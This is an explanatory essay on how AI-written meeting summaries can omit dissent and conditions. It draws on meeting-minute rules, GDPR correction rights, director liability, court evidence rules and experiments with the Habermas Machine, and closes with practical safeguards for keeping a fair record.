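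Minutes of the supplier meeting in this style might read: "The chair decided to move to Tarn, subject to a check of its delivery figures before anyone signs." That sentence includes Priya's condition, which the AI's email omitted, without stating that the team agreed. Like the email, it leaves out the four late mornings. Marek's opposition would appear only if the group had recorded a vote by name or agreed to note his dissent. So the old rule would have prevented the most harmful error in the email, but the managing director still wouldn't know why Marek objected.

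Both rules allow more detail. An organization's own bylaws override Robert's Rules, and Allen reads *Maready* as setting a minimum. After the ruling, the state's legislature decided that one word was too little for closed sessions. Public bodies there must now keep a "general account" that gives an absent person a reasonable understanding of what happened. In 2001 an appeals court approved an account of a discussion about a temporary ban on new racetracks. The account described the county attorney's proposals and the board's response to each, but not what individual members said. This standard may suit AI summaries better than the one for minutes, because the most important readers of a summary are often people who missed the meeting. To give the managing director a reasonable understanding, the summary would have to mention the late deliveries.

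### Why an emailed summary escapes these rules

| | Formal minutes | Emailed AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| First readers | Members, who receive a draft | Everyone on the distribution list |
| Time for corrections | Before approval, and later by motion | None set |
| Who settles a dispute | The group, and occasionally a court | Whoever can edit the document |
| After a correction | A note shows that the text changed | Earlier readers may never find out |

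Nobody at the catering company adopted the email, so Marek has no set point at which to ask the group to correct it. If the email links to a shared document and he has permission to edit it, he can change the text himself, but Tom could then change it back. The managing director has already read the first version and has no reason to open it again.

Under Robert's Rules, a proposed agenda binds the group only after members adopt it at the start of the meeting, and any member can first move to add an item. Most office meetings lack this safeguard. If Priya's team followed these rules, Marek could move to add the delivery figures that the software left out of its draft agenda. Because the team never adopts an agenda, he has to ask Priya for time.

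When people start work from the task list in an emailed AI summary, errors have to be corrected before the work begins. The simplest remedy would be to mark each summary "draft" and correct it at the start of the next meeting, but by then someone may have acted on an error, for example by signing a contract. Formal bodies can often wait several weeks to approve their minutes because members treat the decision, not the minutes, as their authority to act.

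### The right to correct personal data

If the company is in the European Union, data protection law gives Marek another way to seek a correction. Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected without undue delay. They can also have incomplete data completed, for example by adding their own statement, if the purpose of the record calls for it. Article 12 normally gives the organization a month to respond.

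Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. "Marek supported the contract" would clearly qualify, and he could have it corrected. "The team agreed" is a harder case, though he could argue that readers know who was on the team and will conclude that he consented. His claim is weakest for the evidence he cares about most, Tarn's late deliveries, because that is information about a company.

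The right of correction also offers little help against opinions. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, under the law that preceded the GDPR, that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were both personal data. Candidates could use the right of correction if a mix-up of scripts had credited them with another person's answers, or if the comments didn't accurately record what the examiner thought, but not to improve wrong answers. By the same reasoning, Marek could correct a summary that attributed Elena's words to him. But if Tom had said "Marek exaggerates", Marek couldn't have the remark removed just because he disagreed with it. The UK regulator similarly advises that an opinion is hard to call inaccurate if the record clearly shows that it is an opinion and whose it is.

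Article 19 requires an organization to tell recipients about a correction unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. That would alert people who have the old version, but perhaps only those outside the company. In a 2023 case on the related right of access, the Court of Justice held that employees who handle data under their employer's authority are not "recipients", so the managing director might never get a notice. A month is also too long to wait if Tom is about to sign.

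### Directors who dissent

Company directors can lose money if the minutes omit their objections. Section 174 of Delaware's corporation law makes directors personally liable for unlawful dividends and share purchases. A director who dissented can escape liability by having the dissent entered in the books that contain the minutes, when the act occurs or immediately after learning of it.

The Model Business Corporation Act, on which many US states have based their own laws, treats directors present for any board decision as having assented to it unless they objected to holding the meeting, had their dissent or abstention entered in the minutes, or gave written notice of it. They must deliver that notice to the person presiding before the meeting ends, or to the company immediately afterwards. A director who voted in favour can't use this protection.

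In the United Kingdom, the Companies Act 2006 requires companies to keep minutes of directors' meetings for at least ten years. Minutes that the chair has authenticated are evidence of what happened, so directors have good reason to read the draft before the chair signs it. An AI summary probably doesn't count as minutes under the Act. A director who speaks against a decision and relies on the notetaker to record the objection takes a risk that a two-line email to the company secretary would remove.

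### Summaries and transcripts in court

Informal notes can become evidence even if nobody approved them. In US lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Lawyers for employees who sue now routinely ask for meeting recordings, transcripts and summaries, according to a law firm that PYMNTS cites. The law firm Faegre Drinker advises companies to assume that all of these are discoverable (*Permission to Record*, 2025). Once a matter is in litigation, the company must also suspend automatic deletion of related notes.

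A court can still refuse to rely on a summary that a company has handed over. Rule 803(6) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence admits business records that an organization regularly makes at or near the time of an event, from information supplied by someone with knowledge. The other side can have a record excluded by showing that its source or how it was prepared makes it untrustworthy. An AI summary is produced promptly and routinely, but no secretary can testify about why it says "the team agreed". A party could challenge the summary by playing the meeting recording, if the company still has it.

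Correcting a faulty summary can also cause problems. Faegre Drinker recommends checking the summary immediately, then thinking carefully about whether to change and document errors, because altering the record "may present other issues". A company that edits a summary after a dispute begins may appear to be tampering with evidence. That risk is a reason to correct known errors early and visibly rather than leave them in place.

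Lawyers also worry about privilege, the rule that keeps conversations between lawyers and clients out of court. ABC News reports that in February 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered a criminal defendant to give prosecutors documents he had prepared for his lawyers, because he had already shared them with Anthropic's Claude. Those documents weren't meeting notes, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a call with a lawyer stays privileged when an AI notetaker joins it. The New York City Bar Association issued a formal opinion in December 2025 on the ethics of using AI to record and transcribe, according to PYMNTS.

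Public bodies have less freedom to delete records. North Carolina's definition of a public record includes sound recordings and electronic data made or received in public business. Local governments can destroy these records only under official retention rules. A council that uses a notetaker therefore probably creates records it must manage, even if the approved minutes remain the official account. Allen makes the same point about documents that a board chooses not to attach to its minutes.

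### The case for short records and the case for full ones

Corporate lawyers tend to prefer short records. *AI Note-Taking*, a post on the law firm Cooley's governance blog, argues that companies should ban AI notes from board meetings because AI may take sarcasm or an off-the-cuff remark literally, while human note-takers "know what not to include". *Comments on Legal Requirements for Meeting Minutes*, published by USENIX, an association of computing professionals, similarly advises associations against recording who said what, because investigators may one day read the minutes. A short record also lets people change their minds without having to explain an early remark years later.

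Dissenters have reasons to want a fuller record. If the company eventually loses a large client because of Tarn's lateness, a full record would show that Marek warned the others, while one that reads "the team agreed" would spread the blame to him. Faegre Drinker, writing from the company's side, notes that AI notes could prove that somebody was warned of a risk, or that the organization stayed silent about it. The same sentence can protect one person and incriminate another, so advice to keep records short mostly favours the people who made the decision.

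The disagreement is only partly about length. Lawyers worry most about jokes, guesses and half-finished thoughts, which dissenters don't usually need. Dissenters need the decision, its conditions, their own position and their main reason, which take two or three sentences. A company could keep those sentences and delete the transcript once people had checked them. That would leave the conflict over warnings, which some companies would prefer not to have in writing at all. A rule on what to record can't resolve that conflict, because the company and the person who gave the warning want different things.

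### Criticizing an AI-written statement

Formal minutes give members a chance to object, but no experiment described so far shows whether objections improve a text that AI wrote. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this with the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts a statement for a group to endorse. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It is not a notetaker, because people write to it instead of holding a meeting. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, report experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, spending about 15 minutes on each:

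1. Each person privately wrote an opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. One language model drafted 16 possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank them.
3. The system combined the predicted rankings as in an election and kept the winner. It repeated this to produce several statements.
4. The participants ranked these statements themselves, and each privately wrote a critique of the winner.
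5. The system used the critiques to write revised statements, and the participants ranked those.
6. Finally, they chose between the best first statement and the best revised one.

In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. They might have liked it because they had worked on it, so the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements without knowing which ones took the critiques into account. These people also preferred the statements that did. This is the best evidence here that asking people to object to a machine-written text improves it by their own judgment.

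The team also compared the system with human mediators. In 75 groups, one randomly chosen member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements the others preferred. Participants chose the AI's statement over the human's 56% of the time. This comparison had no critique round, so it covers only first drafts. The human mediators weren't professionals, and their statements were shorter, averaging 105 words against the AI's 126. People still endorsed the AI's statements more strongly after the researchers accounted for length. Outside raters found the AI's text clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority view.

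Agreement within groups also rose by about eight points on average. The researchers measured it as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise equals roughly one switch in every five groups. Agreement didn't change in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions.

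### What happened to minority views

Tessler and colleagues used software to place every opinion and statement on a line between "disagree" and "agree". They then calculated how much weight the minority's opinions had in each statement's position. The minority made up 29% of participants on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority's opinions average 1 on the line and the minority's average 0, the first statement falls at 0.71 and the revised one at 0.64. The researchers suggest that the first draft appealed to the majority, which prompted critiques from the minority.

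That result looks better than the one in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, where all the models tested represented minority opinions less well on average. But the tasks were very different, because the Habermas Machine handled about five opinions instead of 1,000, its developers had trained it on people's rankings, and participants could complain about the draft. The measures also differed, and a statement can move towards the minority because its tone is milder, without mentioning any of the minority's reasons. "The group has some reservations about Tarn" would be closer to Marek's position than "the team agreed", but the managing director still wouldn't know about the four mornings.

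Although dissenters gained influence over the text, people more often moved toward the majority's position than toward theirs. Across the three sets of groups, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. The shift isn't necessarily unfair, because the people who changed their minds may have heard good arguments. But an organization that used the method to record a decision should also keep everyone's original opinion, or the final statement could hide how much people disagreed at the start.

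### Criticism of the Habermas Machine

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the design overvalues agreement, keeps participants apart, and reduces their role to writing and rating opinions. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement a machine can produce. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe adds that Habermas did not argue that discussion should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated these objections, writing that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of continuing disagreement, and that private mediation loses the non-verbal cues and personal relationships of a meeting.

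Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, calls the result "underdetermined". People may rank a statement highly because they have worked through their differences, or because the AI found wording that nobody minds, and rankings can't distinguish between the two. Flechtner would instead test whether members come to share an understanding of how their reasons lead to their choices. Marek and Tom, for example, might still disagree about Tarn but both accept that the choice depends on whether punctuality is worth 12%. Agreement didn't rise in the groups that only read one another's opinions, which shows that the mediated process did more than expose people to other views, but not that it helped them reason.

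Flechtner also presents evidence that groups of AI agents deliberate poorly and that they start with about a third of the diversity of views found in human groups. This evidence is less relevant to the Habermas Machine, because people supplied the opinions and critiques.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the developers, raises further problems. With very large groups, the system might produce bland statements that everyone can endorse because they have little content. To be fair, it must also predict everyone's preferences equally well, which may be harder for people who don't write standard English. The paper suggests letting participants see and correct these predictions. Similarly, a notetaker could show Marek the line "Marek: agrees" and let him correct it before sending the summary to anyone.

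### Objecting anonymously through an AI

In the Habermas Machine, everybody spoke through the AI and nobody had a higher rank. An experiment in South Korea suggests that these conditions matter. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes 96 people in 24 groups, each with three seniors and one dissenting junior, much like the groups in Lee and colleagues' smaller study. In some groups, the AI wrote its own counterarguments. In others, the junior could send a view to the AI, which passed it on anonymously.

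Juniors were again more satisfied and felt less isolated when the AI made its own counterarguments. When it relayed their views, they participated more but were less satisfied and felt less safe speaking up. Seniors discounted these messages because they thought a machine had written them, so the juniors saw their arguments ignored. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) also reports that the two kinds of message often looked alike to the majority.

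This counts against a button that lets people correct a summary anonymously through the notetaker. A note saying "An attendee disputes this line" would protect a trainee, but colleagues could dismiss it as a software error. For people who can't safely object themselves, it might work better to have a trusted colleague check the point and raise it under the colleague's own name, though the experiment didn't test that.

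### Six practical measures

None of the studies described here tested the following measures in ordinary workplaces, so the assessments below rest on evidence about related tasks and on what each measure makes possible.

| Measure | What it can fix | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Links from each line to the transcript | Wrong names, numbers and wording | Omitted points have no line to click on |
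| A required section for disagreement | Missing objections and conditions | The AI may exaggerate a minor difference to fill it |
| A comment period | Omissions that attendees notice | It takes time, and junior staff may stay silent |
| Visible edits | Secret rewriting | The faulty first version remains available |
| A named person responsible | Errors that everyone leaves to someone else | That person gains influence over the record |
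| No notetaker in some meetings | Leaks and unwanted evidence | Nobody can check the notes against a recording |

Links from the summary to the transcript let readers verify a claim quickly, but they mainly help with what the summary includes. Marek could click on "They also discussed delivery times" and find his speech, but he would have no link for the check missing from the summary. Links also require the company to keep the transcript, the document its lawyers would most like to delete. One compromise is to delete it when the comment period ends, unless someone disputes the summary or the law requires the company to keep it.

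Meeting summaries can address omissions directly by including a required section for disagreement. The section should list objections, who made them, and any conditions on the decision. If there are no entries, it should allow "none recorded" rather than "none", because a notetaker that relies on audio can't detect silent disagreement, such as a shake of the head. An audit can show whether the section captures the objections people raised.

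The comment period has the best experimental support, from the Habermas Machine's critique round. But participants there had to write a critique, whereas busy employees can ignore an email. Since the Microsoft employees struggled to add missing points, "What is missing?" is probably a better question than "Is this correct?" If five people spend three minutes each on a summary, a company with 20 such meetings a week uses five hours of staff time. That is hard to justify for routine updates but reasonable for a two-year contract. The comment period should end before anybody acts on the decision, and people who missed the meeting should receive the summary only once it has ended.

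Visible edits let readers see what changed, when, and at whose request. They also protect the company from suspicion that it quietly rewrote the record. If two people can't agree on a line, the summary can include both versions. This works better than a vote when the dispute is about what one of them said.

Somebody still has to send the summary, collect the comments and make the changes. Naming that person restores the minute-taker's role and the influence that came with it. Nobody should have the job at a meeting about their own proposal. Whoever does it should be able to correct obvious errors alone but not remove an objection without asking the person who made it.

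A ban makes sense for conversations with lawyers, and perhaps for personnel matters. People can also switch the notetaker off for part of a meeting, as a lawyer quoted by ABC News prefers. But a meeting without AI notes should still have a record. If Priya had turned the notetaker off, she could have read one sentence aloud before everyone left: "We're going with Tarn if the delivery figures hold up, and Marek is against it because they were late four mornings out of twenty." Marek could have corrected her on the spot.
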